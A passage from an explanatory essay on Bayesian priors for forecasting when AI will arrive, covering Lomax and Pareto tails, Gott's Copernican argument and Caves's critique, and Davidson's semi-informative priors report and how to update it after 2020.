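The average rate is α/β. If the rate is λ, the probability of t years without the event is e^(−λt). Multiplying the density by this factor gives

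λ^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β. Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post that shares the title *The Lindy Effect* with Ord's paper, calls this the "just add the age" trick. The forecaster's hazard after t silent years is the new average rate, α/(β + t). Averaging e^(−λt) over the original gamma distribution gives the survival function:

S(t) = (β/(β + t))^α.

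This is the Lomax distribution, and the Lomax forecaster in the four-prior table used it with α = 1 and β = 10. Each possible rate is constant and would produce an exponential on its own, but the average of those exponentials has a Pareto tail, where S(t) falls as a power of t.

Both parameters have a practical meaning. The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen α arrivals in β years, so α plays the part of Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success. Their rule is the case where α = 1 and β = 0. For a given starting rate, a small α means that the forecaster is very unsure of the rate and a large α means that they are confident. Four forecasters who all start with a rate of 10% a year can therefore end up far apart:

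| α | β | Hazard after 10 silent years | Hazard after 70 silent years | Median remaining time after 70 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.3% | 0.7% | 225 years |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 80 years |
| 3 | 30 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 26 years |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.9% | 9.3% | 7.4 years |

The forecaster in the last row starts out nearly certain of the rate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so seventy years without the event barely change their estimate. As α and β grow together, the Lomax curve approaches the exponential curve, which is the prior of someone with no doubt about the rate.

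The average remaining wait is (β + t)/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* applies the corresponding rule for a Pareto distribution to a late project. With α = 2 and a clock that starts at year one to simplify the formula, the average remaining time is one year at the start and two years if the project is still unfinished a year later.

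### Mixed populations

The same arithmetic applies to a population of objects with different rates. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, half with a 30% chance of failing each year and half with a 2% chance. In the first year, 160 fail, or 16%. After five years, about 84 fragile machines and 452 sturdy ones are still running. About 34 of these 536 fail in the sixth year, which is 6.4%, as in the table of two worlds. An engineer who did not know there were two kinds of machine might wrongly conclude that machines become more reliable with use.

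Frank Proschan identified this effect in data on the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan 2000, reprinted from 1963) reports that the failure rate seemed to fall with time when he pooled the data from the whole fleet. When he analysed each airplane separately, the times between failures followed an exponential distribution. The rates differed between airplanes, and pooling them made the failure rate seem to fall.

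Proschan could check his explanation by examining each airplane separately. A forecaster of AI arrival has only one case, and the mixture consists of their own beliefs about it. Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, found in the recorded lifespans of many objects, from an epistemic one, found in a person's estimates for a single object. Observers can test the empirical effect directly, but for the epistemic one Ord suggests asking which priors, models and evidence would produce it.

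### How far the result extends

Ord gives the unknown constant rate a uniform prior between zero and some maximum K. Averaging the exponentials gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1. The hazard is then close to 1/t. After seventy years without the event, it is about 1.4% a year whether K was 0.2 or 1, because rates above 0.2, which only the larger K allowed, have become very unlikely. The tail's exponent depends on the shape of the prior density near a rate of zero. The uniform prior and the gamma prior with α = 1 both have a roughly constant density there, so both give an exponent of 1.

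The possible rates need not be constant over time. Suppose the hazard is k·t^b, where the forecaster knows the power b but not the scale k, and gives k a uniform prior starting at zero. Ord shows that the tail is still a power law, with exponent b + 1. If b = 1, the true hazard rises linearly from zero, but the forecaster's estimate of it is 2/t in the long run. After seventy years without the event, this is 2.9% a year, and the median remaining time is 29 years. As the wait continues, the estimated hazard falls and the median remaining time grows, because the forecaster shifts towards smaller values of k fast enough to outweigh the rise in the hazard.

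Ord finds that the tail is no longer heavy if the hazard grows exponentially, as k·e^(gt) with a known growth rate g. For late dates, S(t) is proportional to e^(−gt), and the forecaster's hazard settles at g. If growth is 10% a year, each year without the event lowers the average estimate of k by about as much as that year's growth raises the hazard. The forecast therefore stays at about 10% a year, with a median remaining time of seven years, as it would under an exponential prior. Ord suggests that this may be why human lifespans show no Lindy effect, since the risk of death rises roughly exponentially in later life.

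Suppose instead that the rate is constant but the forecaster is sure it is at least ε. The hazard under Ord's uniform prior then approaches ε + 1/t. With a floor of 0.5%, the hazard is 1.9% after seventy years without the event and 0.6% after a thousand. The tail takes centuries to become nearly exponential, but the floor shortens the median remaining time much sooner. After seventy years without the event, that median is 43 years with the floor and 70 years without it. A forecaster who quotes 70 years for AI therefore has to believe that the yearly chance could be far below 0.5%.

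An unknown rate is only one way to get a heavy tail. Ord describes another, from the essayist Nassim Taleb, in which an object's health moves up and down at random and the object fails when its health falls to a minimum level. The tail has an exponent of 1/2, and the median remaining life is three times the current age. An object that has survived is probably in better health than it was at the start, whereas the unknown rate in the earlier examples never changed.

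### How much a forecaster learns from one silent year

Under the gamma prior, one more year without AI reduces the hazard from α/(β + t) to α/(β + t + 1), a proportional fall of 1/(β + t + 1) whatever the value of α. With α = 1 and β close to zero, a forecaster who has already counted seventy such years lowers the hazard from 1/70 (1.43% a year) to 1/71 (1.41%). That is a proportional fall of 1.4%, so another year without AI should hardly change the forecaster's estimate.

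A forecaster with α = 1 and β = 3, whose initial median is three years, should react much more strongly. One year without the event reduces their hazard from 33% to 25%. Three years without it reduce the hazard to 17% and double the median remaining time from three years to six.

The revision can be even larger if the forecaster has a theory with a deadline. Suppose they put 80% on the theory that current methods are enough, in which case AI will arrive within three years, with each year equally likely. They put the other 20% on a slow world where the yearly chance is 2%.

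| Silent years | Probability that the three-year theory is right | Next-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 37% |
| 2 | 58% | 59% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% |

Over the first two years without AI, the forecaster becomes less confident in the theory but more confident that AI will arrive in the following year, as with the desk drawers. A third year without AI refutes the theory, and the median remaining time rises from less than two years at the start to 34 years. A forecaster who then extends the theory to a fourth year is using a different prior, and should have put some probability on that year from the beginning.

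A year without AI shifts the odds between two theories more when its probability differs more between them. If the yearly chance of AI is 30% under one theory and 2% under the other, about seven years without AI shift the odds by a factor of ten toward the second. If the chances are 2% and 1%, the same shift takes about 227 years, because a year without AI is 98% likely under one theory and 99% likely under the other. A few more years without AI can therefore be strong evidence against the view that it would arrive almost immediately, but they barely help to distinguish one low yearly chance from another.

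The starting date matters for the same reason. Under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, counting seventy years without success gives a hazard of 1.4%. Someone who thinks AI only became possible twenty years ago, perhaps because computers were too weak before then, would count only twenty years and get 5%. The fifty earlier years are not evidence about the yearly chance if success was impossible throughout them.

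### Gott's argument from age alone

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit had probably come at no special time in the wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, with a quarter of its life over, the wall would have three times its current age left to stand, and at the end it would have a third of its current age left. Gott therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

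In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) applied the idea to the human species. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special. For a 95% interval, the observer assumes they are in the middle 95% of the species' total lifespan, so between 1/40 and 39/40 of it has passed. If the species' current age is t, its remaining time is then between t/39 and 39t. More generally, the chance that something of age t lasts at least another Yt is 1/(1 + Y).

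For a field that has gone seventy years without AI, the 95% interval for the remaining wait is 1.8 to 2,730 years. The median is seventy years, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 12.5%. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives the same figures, although Gott's reasoning does not involve rates or trials.

In a Bayesian version of the argument, Gott begins with a log-uniform prior on the total lifespan, which gives the range from 10 to 100 years the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. Its density at a lifespan T is proportional to 1/T. If the observer arrives at a random moment in that lifespan, the likelihood of any particular age up to T is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for all lifespans longer than the current age t, so the chance that the total lifespan exceeds T is t/T. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight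 Program*, Gott (2007) compares this to an old problem about a traveller who boards tram number 100 in an unfamiliar town. If the trams are numbered consecutively from 1, the traveller should think the town is equally likely to have more or fewer than 200 trams.

#### Tests and bets

Gott tested his formula on the 44 plays and musicals that were open on and off Broadway on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within their predicted 95% intervals. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016 and that no prediction had failed. Gott also tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. Assuming none would stay in office past the age of 100, he counted 295 correct predictions, 17 wrong ones and one undecided.

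These are good results for a method that uses only one number, but the intervals are wide, with an upper limit always 1,521 times the lower one. The tests also cover many objects at different stages of their lives, whereas a forecast of AI arrival concerns one object whose age the forecaster already knows.

The physicist Carlton Caves centres his criticism on this distinction. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that if someone picks a dog at random, without regard to its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once they learn that the dog is fourteen, however, only their beliefs about the lifespans of dogs that reach fourteen are relevant. They should therefore update their original prior as they would for any other survival function.

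In 1999 Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000. He declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott replied that the oldest dogs were special by definition and that his formula applied to a random dog, or to all 24 together. He expected his 95% intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24.

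The two positions are consistent with each other. The formula can work for the whole group and still fail badly for the old dogs, because its errors for the young dogs offset its errors for the old ones. But that doesn't help someone who wants a forecast for a particular old dog.

Caves also disputes the Bayesian derivation. The chance that an observer arriving at a random time finds something still in progress is proportional to its lifespan T, which cancels the factor of 1/T from the random moment of observation, so the forecaster needs a prior proportional to 1/T² to get Gott's formula. Gott answers that the cancellation applies when the forecaster knows the typical scale of lifespans. If the scale is unknown, he argues, averaging over all possible scales still gives the log-uniform prior, even after accounting for the greater chance of observing long-lived things.

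Whoever is right about the derivation, the prior that Caves identifies follows from assuming that an event has a constant rate and that every rate is equally likely. The density of the waiting time T is then proportional to 1/T². A forecaster who uses Gott's numbers for AI therefore makes the same predictions as someone who assumes a constant rate but knows nothing about its value. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best choice only when the forecaster cannot identify any relevant timescale.

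He gives baseball as a case where there is one. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005. Treating all thirty major-league teams as equally likely to win each year gives 26%. The White Sox did win in 2005. One win is not enough to tell which figure was better, but a forecaster who knows the number of teams has a reason to prefer the constant rate.

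#### Calibrated but inaccurate

Ord explains how the rule can pass tests like Gott's even where its estimates are bad. Suppose everyone lived to exactly eighty, and on each birthday someone estimated that the person would live as long again. Half the estimates would be too low, because they were made before the age of forty, and half would be too high, so as a group they would be perfectly calibrated. But a ten-year-old would be given ten more years instead of seventy, and a seventy-year-old would be given seventy instead of ten.

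Ord proves that this balance holds for any distribution of lifespans. The true median remaining time is also balanced, but it has the smallest average error too. Gott's rule matches the true median at every age only under a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. For any other distribution, a forecaster who knows the survival curve can do better, often by a large margin.

Bill Clinton's presidency shows how much extra information can narrow a prediction. He had been in office for 127 days when Gott's paper appeared, and the formula gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional rules and the risks of death or removal narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days, which is within all three intervals.

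Gott also says he would not apply his formula at a wedding, because guests come to see the marriage begin and so have not arrived at a random moment in it. A similar problem affects AI forecasts if people ask about AI's arrival mainly because recent systems have impressed them. The seventy years since the field began may then be a poor guide to the remaining wait, and the forecaster needs evidence about how long comparable projects have taken.

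## Setting the prior for AI from other hard projects

A field's age is evidence about when it will succeed, but forecasters usually have other evidence too, such as how long comparable projects have taken. Tom Davidson combined the two in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether it has produced AGI, but nothing else about what its systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by a later date.

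He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Most of his figures concern the end of 2036. He chose that date because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

### Laplace's rule applied to AI

Davidson began with Laplace's rule and counted each calendar year since 1956 as a failed trial. Sixty-four failures by the end of 2020 give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

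The prior behind the 20% also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known that. The Jeffreys prior does little better, giving 82% for the first ten years. As with Ada and Byron's earthquakes, the result also depends on the length of a trial. Laplace's rule gives 83% for the first decade with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

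Excessive optimism in 1956 also makes the 2020 forecast too high. Under Laplace's rule, the sixty-four failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A forecaster who expected the problem to be hard from the start has a second reason for doubt and should give a lower probability. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the longer work, Davidson compares the mistake to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, which ignores what everyone knows about how long buildings last.

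### A lower starting probability

Davidson kept the assumption of a constant but unknown yearly chance and changed the prior on it. He used a beta distribution, a standard family of priors for an unknown probability that includes Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior. Two numbers determine its shape. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The other number is the number of virtual successes, v. The smaller v is, the faster failures lower the estimated chance of success.

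The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen v successes in vN trials, a success rate of 1/N. After n real failures, there are still v successes, but now in vN + n trials, so the chance of success in the next year is

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. In continuous time, the formula gives the hazard of a Lomax distribution with α = v and β = vN, so Davidson's priors have Pareto tails.

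With v = 1, the chance of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), and the median wait is N − 1 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies a median wait of 299 years. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 and sees 64 failures will make the same forecasts from then on as one who starts at 1/364 and has seen none.

To choose v, Davidson imagined starting with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then seeing a century of failure. With v = 0.1, the yearly chance falls to 1/1100, which he thought far too large a change. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/110, which he thought too small a change, because a century of failure has just a 37% chance if the true yearly chance is 1/100. A value of 0.1 might suit someone who thinks AGI must be either very easy or very hard, and 10 might suit someone who has studied many similar projects. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which lower the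 yearly chance to 1/300 and 1/200 respectively.

The next table shows the effect of v when the first-trial probability is 1/300 and the count starts in 1956. As v grows without limit, the prior becomes exponential.

| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 64 failures | AGI by the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance, as seen in 1956, of no AGI after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/940 | 1.6% | 70% |
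| 0.5 | 1/428 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 1 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 23% |
| 10 | 1/306 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| No limit (exponential) | 1/300 | 5.2% | 3.5% |

For the years up to 2036, the exponential prior and Davidson's heavy-tailed prior with v = 1 differ by one percentage point, because sixty-four years of failure are weak evidence against a yearly chance of 1/300. Over a thousand years, their probabilities of no success differ by a factor of more than six. Davidson rejects the exponential because it keeps the yearly chance at 1/300 however long the failures continue. He considers that chance reasonable at the start, but not after 10,000 years of failure.

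### What comparable projects suggest

The first-trial probability affects the forecast much more than v does, within the range Davidson considers reasonable. He estimated this probability from four reference classes, or groups of cases that resemble AGI in some relevant way.

He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so he adjusted for projects that hadn't, which the list leaves out. His conservative estimate gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort. With v = 1, this means a first-trial probability of 1/300, because 100/(299 + 100) is about 25%. His optimistic estimate, 50% within fifty years, means about 1/50. He thought a first-trial probability below 1/3000, or about 3% within a century, would be too pessimistic for a goal that most experts consider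 feasible.

AGI might also transform work and society, which very few technologies have done. Davidson suggests two candidates in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution, which would give a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. But technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times. If the chance of a transformation is proportional to the amount of technological progress in a year, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 130. Davidson treats this as an upper limit for AGI because a transformation could come from some other technology.

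Another check is whether the method gives sensible answers for other technologies. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, which doesn't match recent history. He expects fewer than 0.5 per decade, so he caps the first-trial probability at 1/100. Someone who expected fewer than 0.25 would cap it at 1/300. He puts little trust in these exact numbers.

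The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, studied notable conjectures and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Davidson still considered this the least informative of his four classes, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

Davidson combined the classes by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He avoided much higher values partly because he thought they made past failures too strong as evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster initially puts 20% on AGI being impossible and starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise that 20% to 67%, which Davidson found implausibly large. Starting from 1/100, they raise it only to 29%.

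### When to start counting

Davidson mainly counted failures from 1956, but he tested other starting dates. One was around 2000, by which time a billion dollars could buy computing power comparable with some estimates for the human brain. Another was around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. A third was 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work. The table gives the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for each starting date, with v = 1.

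| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes little difference, because the extra forty-four failures add little information. The last column is misleading because it gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a twentieth-century one. Davidson corrected for this by weighting each earlier year by its technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as only 139 modern years, and the 0.22% at 1/300 becomes 3.1%. Weighting by population or economic growth gives similar results.

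### How Davidson reached 8%

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he treated each calendar year as a trial. It rose to 8% when he defined trials by research effort instead, and to 15% when he used computing power, since both were growing quickly. He gave each of these three approaches an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far, he arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

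His low estimate for 2036 was 1%. It used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gave no weight to computing power, and assigned a 20% probability to AI being impossible. His high estimate was 18%, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and most of the weight on later starting dates.

The weights change for the same reason as in the earlier example of the fast and slow worlds. Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By the end of 2020, sixty-four failures should have changed those weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. The forecast probability of AI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% under the original equal weights.

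Davidson at first thought this adjustment was optional, but found that leaving it out makes a forecaster inconsistent. In his example, Alex gives equal probability to two theories about a button. Under one, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never does. Alex therefore thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the button will stay silent however often he presses it. But if he never updates the probabilities of the two theories, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. These beliefs contradict each other, so someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he would accept but that would be certain to lose him money.

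### Six more years without AGI

Davidson published his figures in 2021, and a forecaster who uses the method now has to update them. Take his central case for calendar years, N = 300 and v = 1. With n failures so far and m years left until the end of 2036, the probability of AGI in those years is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

At the end of 2020, n was 64 and m was 16, so the probability was 16/379, or 4.2%. If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, n will be 70 and m will be 10, and the probability will be 10/379, or 2.6%.

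Almost all of this fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. Six more failures barely change the estimated difficulty of AGI, moving the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. If the forecaster had ignored those failures and still started from 1/364, the probability for the remaining ten years would have been 10/373, or 2.7%. For a sixteen-year window, the probability is 4.2% both before and after the six failures.

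| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026 | Points lost to the shorter window | Points lost to six more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.005 |

The median date changes much more than the yearly chance. With N = 300, the median was 363 years away at the end of 2020 (2383) and will be 369 years away at the end of 2026 (2395). Each year without AI moves it two years later, as with the Lomax prior in the earlier four-prior table.

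Davidson did a similar calculation for his blended forecast. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the probability that it arrives by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. The shorter window alone would reduce it to about 5.5%. It falls further partly because the blend includes approaches that imply faster progress, and these lose more weight when AGI does not arrive.

The sixty-four failures up to 2020 limit how optimistic a forecaster can be. With v = 1, even a forecaster who began nearly certain that AGI would arrive in the first year can give it at most a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. With v = 0.5, the limit is about 11%. But the failures cannot justify great pessimism. With a first-year probability of 1/1000, the forecast for the next sixteen years was 1.6% before any research and 1.5% after sixty-four failures. Someone who gives a 1% chance by 2036 must already have expected AGI to take many centuries,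 or be using evidence from outside the method.

### The case for a Pareto prior

Eight years before Davidson's report, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen (2013) proposed a Pareto prior in *Predicting AGI*. They were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, not when AGI itself would arrive, according to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate. They compared this moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, before take-off. Before people have that clear idea, a forecaster has little to go on except the time that has passed.

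One of their arguments for the Pareto prior uses dimensional analysis, which requires that a forecast not depend on the units of time. If the time already waited is the only timescale the forecaster knows, the chance that the wait doubles must be the same after twenty years as after thirty. So if S(t) is the probability that the wait lasts longer than t, S(2t)/S(t) must be the same for every t, as must the ratio for any other multiple. Only a power of t has this property, so the distribution must be Pareto.

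Another argument uses stable distributions, which are the possible limits when many independent random quantities are added. If a project has many stages whose lengths vary so widely that the variance is infinite, its total length can approach a stable distribution with a Pareto tail, but if the variance is finite, the total approaches a bell curve. The argument therefore depends on already expecting individual stages to have heavy tails. Fallenstein and Mennen also appealed to Laplace's rule and an unknown constant rate, which leads to a Pareto tail as described above.

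A bell curve for the date of AGI has such a thin tail that, after a long delay, each further year of failure makes the forecaster more confident of success in the next. Davidson credits others with this objection and agrees that becoming steadily more confident after 500 years of failure would be unreasonable.

MIRI reports their conclusion that a Pareto prior calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed prior with the same median. For example, a Pareto prior with exponent 1 and a median wait of fifty years gives a 17% chance that the event happens in the next ten years. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of twenty years gives 2%. The Pareto prior also gives a 20% chance of waiting more than 200 years, which is practically impossible under the bell curve.

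Davidson accepts the Pareto shape for very long waits but not for the next few decades. Under a Pareto prior, the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure is the same as the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. With an exponent of 1, both chances are 50%. Davidson objects that even before they started, people had good reason to expect AGI to be hard, so the chance in the second year should be much lower than 50%.

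Davidson's own central prior, with N = 300 and v = 1, gives a 0.3% chance of success in the second year if the first fails. After thirty years of failure, it gives 8% for the next thirty, and after 300 years, 33% for the next 300. The chance of success over a further period as long as the one already elapsed gets close to 50% only after thousands of years. The field will be seventy years old at the end of 2026, which is still early by that standard. For the following ten years, his prior gives a 2.6% chance of AGI, compared with 12.5% for a Pareto prior with exponent 1.

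As with Gott's rule, the Pareto figure is better only if the forecaster has no other timescale to use, which here would mean the reference classes are uninformative. The comparison treats both priors as forecasts of AGI, but Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting an earlier event.

### Does the yearly chance have to be constant?

Researchers build on earlier results, so a year of AI research is not an independent attempt with the same odds as every other year. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson concedes this and discusses it at length in his reply to two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

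One of his answers is to start counting later, perhaps in 1966, once researchers had had time to do the groundwork. He admits this is crude, since the true chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero. He also tried models that require several steps, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

Davidson argues in an appendix that the assumption doesn't need to be true. A forecaster can discard the story about trials and treat the resulting curve as a direct statement of how likely AGI is in each year. Davidson expects that another reasonable curve would change the answer by less than a factor of two, provided it reflects the same views about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure.

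To support this, he compares his prior with an exponential prior and with a uniform prior that gives each year the same probability as the first. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, he reports probabilities of AGI by 2036 of 4.2%, 5.2% and 5.3%, respectively. At 1/100, he reports 8.9%, 15% and 16%. The figures for the uniform prior are too low because they are probabilities as of 1956 and don't account for AGI's absence since then. After sixty-four years without AGI, a uniform prior of 1% a year has only 36 percentage points left, and 16 of them fall before the end of 2036. The correct figure is therefore 16/36, or 44%. At 1/300, it is 6.8%.

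His claim therefore holds for this comparison at his central estimate but fails at the top of his range. Davidson also rejects the uniform prior because it requires a date by which AGI is certain, which would be 2056 at 1% a year. He acknowledges that a forecaster with good grounds for such a deadline should not use his method.

### How much depends on judgement

Davidson says his estimates of the first-trial probability could reasonably be three times higher or lower, and perhaps more. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2020 forecast of 4.2% for AGI by 2036. Changing only that probability by a factor of three gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who gave much weight to the ancient ambitions would be far more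 pessimistic.

He defends his choice by contrasting AGI with alchemy. An established scientific field has made AGI a central aim, most experts think it is possible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. Someone applying the method to alchemy should use an earlier starting date, a lower first-trial probability and a higher chance of impossibility. This is a good answer to the objection that the method would make any wild idea look likely, but it does not show that 1/300 is a better estimate for AGI than 1/100 or 1/1000.

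Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. They focus on whether AGI would transform society. One of Davidson's reference classes depends on the answer, because someone who doubts that AGI would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution has no reason to include it among transformative technologies.

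The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and force readers to search for them. Davidson's report lists its main inputs in a table near the beginning and includes a tool for changing them. The arguments for the values are harder to follow because they depend on several supplementary documents and many small judgements.

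The reference classes also rely on words such as "ambitious" and "transformative", which would apply equally well to a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI, and Davidson acknowledges that his estimates might not change if the definition did. Testing the method on past predictions would help show whether it works at all. He proposed collecting technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well the method would have forecast them, but he left this for future research.

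Another objection is that a single probability does not show how little the forecaster knows. In Davidson's prior, v measures this uncertainty, but readers cannot infer v from the 8% alone. His range of 1% to 18% is more informative, although it also depends on his judgement about which inputs are reasonable.

### Evidence about how close AGI is

The person in isolation never sees an AI system, so the method ignores most of what people now discuss when they forecast AGI. Davidson did this deliberately because he wanted a starting point that a forecaster could adjust with evidence from expert surveys, computing trends, economic history and AI systems themselves. He also noted that such a starting point is sometimes useless, for example when predicting the release of a phone whose maker has announced the launch date, or transistor counts that have followed a steady trend for decades.

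When he wrote, he thought the missing evidence made his near-term figures too high. AI systems were still far from human ability at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he did not expect them to catch up within a few years, so he suggested the calculation that rules out AGI before 2025.

The omission matters more after the progress of 2021 to 2026, and for many forecasters it now shifts the forecast in the opposite direction. Some researchers argue, as the *Nature* comment described earlier does, that current systems already count as AGI by reasonable standards. The person in isolation would know only of six more failures and would lower their forecast to 2.6%.

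A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence using odds. At the end of 2026, the central prior gives odds of 10 to 369 for AGI by the end of 2036. Suppose the forecaster thinks the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. The odds become 100 to 369, a probability of 21%. The probability would be 7.5% if the progress was three times as likely, and 45% if it was thirty times as likely.

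The tenfold difference between those last two judgements matters more than the choice of first-trial probability within Davidson's range, since moving from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the odds only about sixfold. A forecaster who makes this adjustment should choose the first-trial probability without considering recent systems, so that the same progress doesn't raise the forecast twice.

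## When the yearly chance changes: growing inputs and required steps

A prior on calendar years gives 1957 and 2020 the same true chance of success, although far more people worked on AI in 2020, with far more powerful computers. A forecaster can instead put the prior on the amount of effort needed to develop AI, and then work out how fast the field is putting in that effort.

Let x(t) be the total effort by time t, on whatever scale the forecaster chooses, and let g(x) be the hazard per unit of effort. The hazard per year is then

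h(t) = g(x(t)) · dx/dt,

which is the hazard per unit of effort multiplied by the number of units that the field gets through in a year. The survival function S(t) is the probability that AI requires more effort than x(t). The yearly chance can therefore fall for two reasons. Failures may make the forecaster more pessimistic about each unit of effort, or the field may start getting through fewer units a year.

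### Why count in percentages

Davidson defines one kind of trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years devoted to AI. He uses a percentage rather than a fixed number of researcher-years because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take. With percentages, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. If a trial were a fixed number of researcher-years and the total grew by 11% a year, the total would double in under seven years, and that period would contain as many trials as the whole history of the field.

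He supports this with a model of research from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

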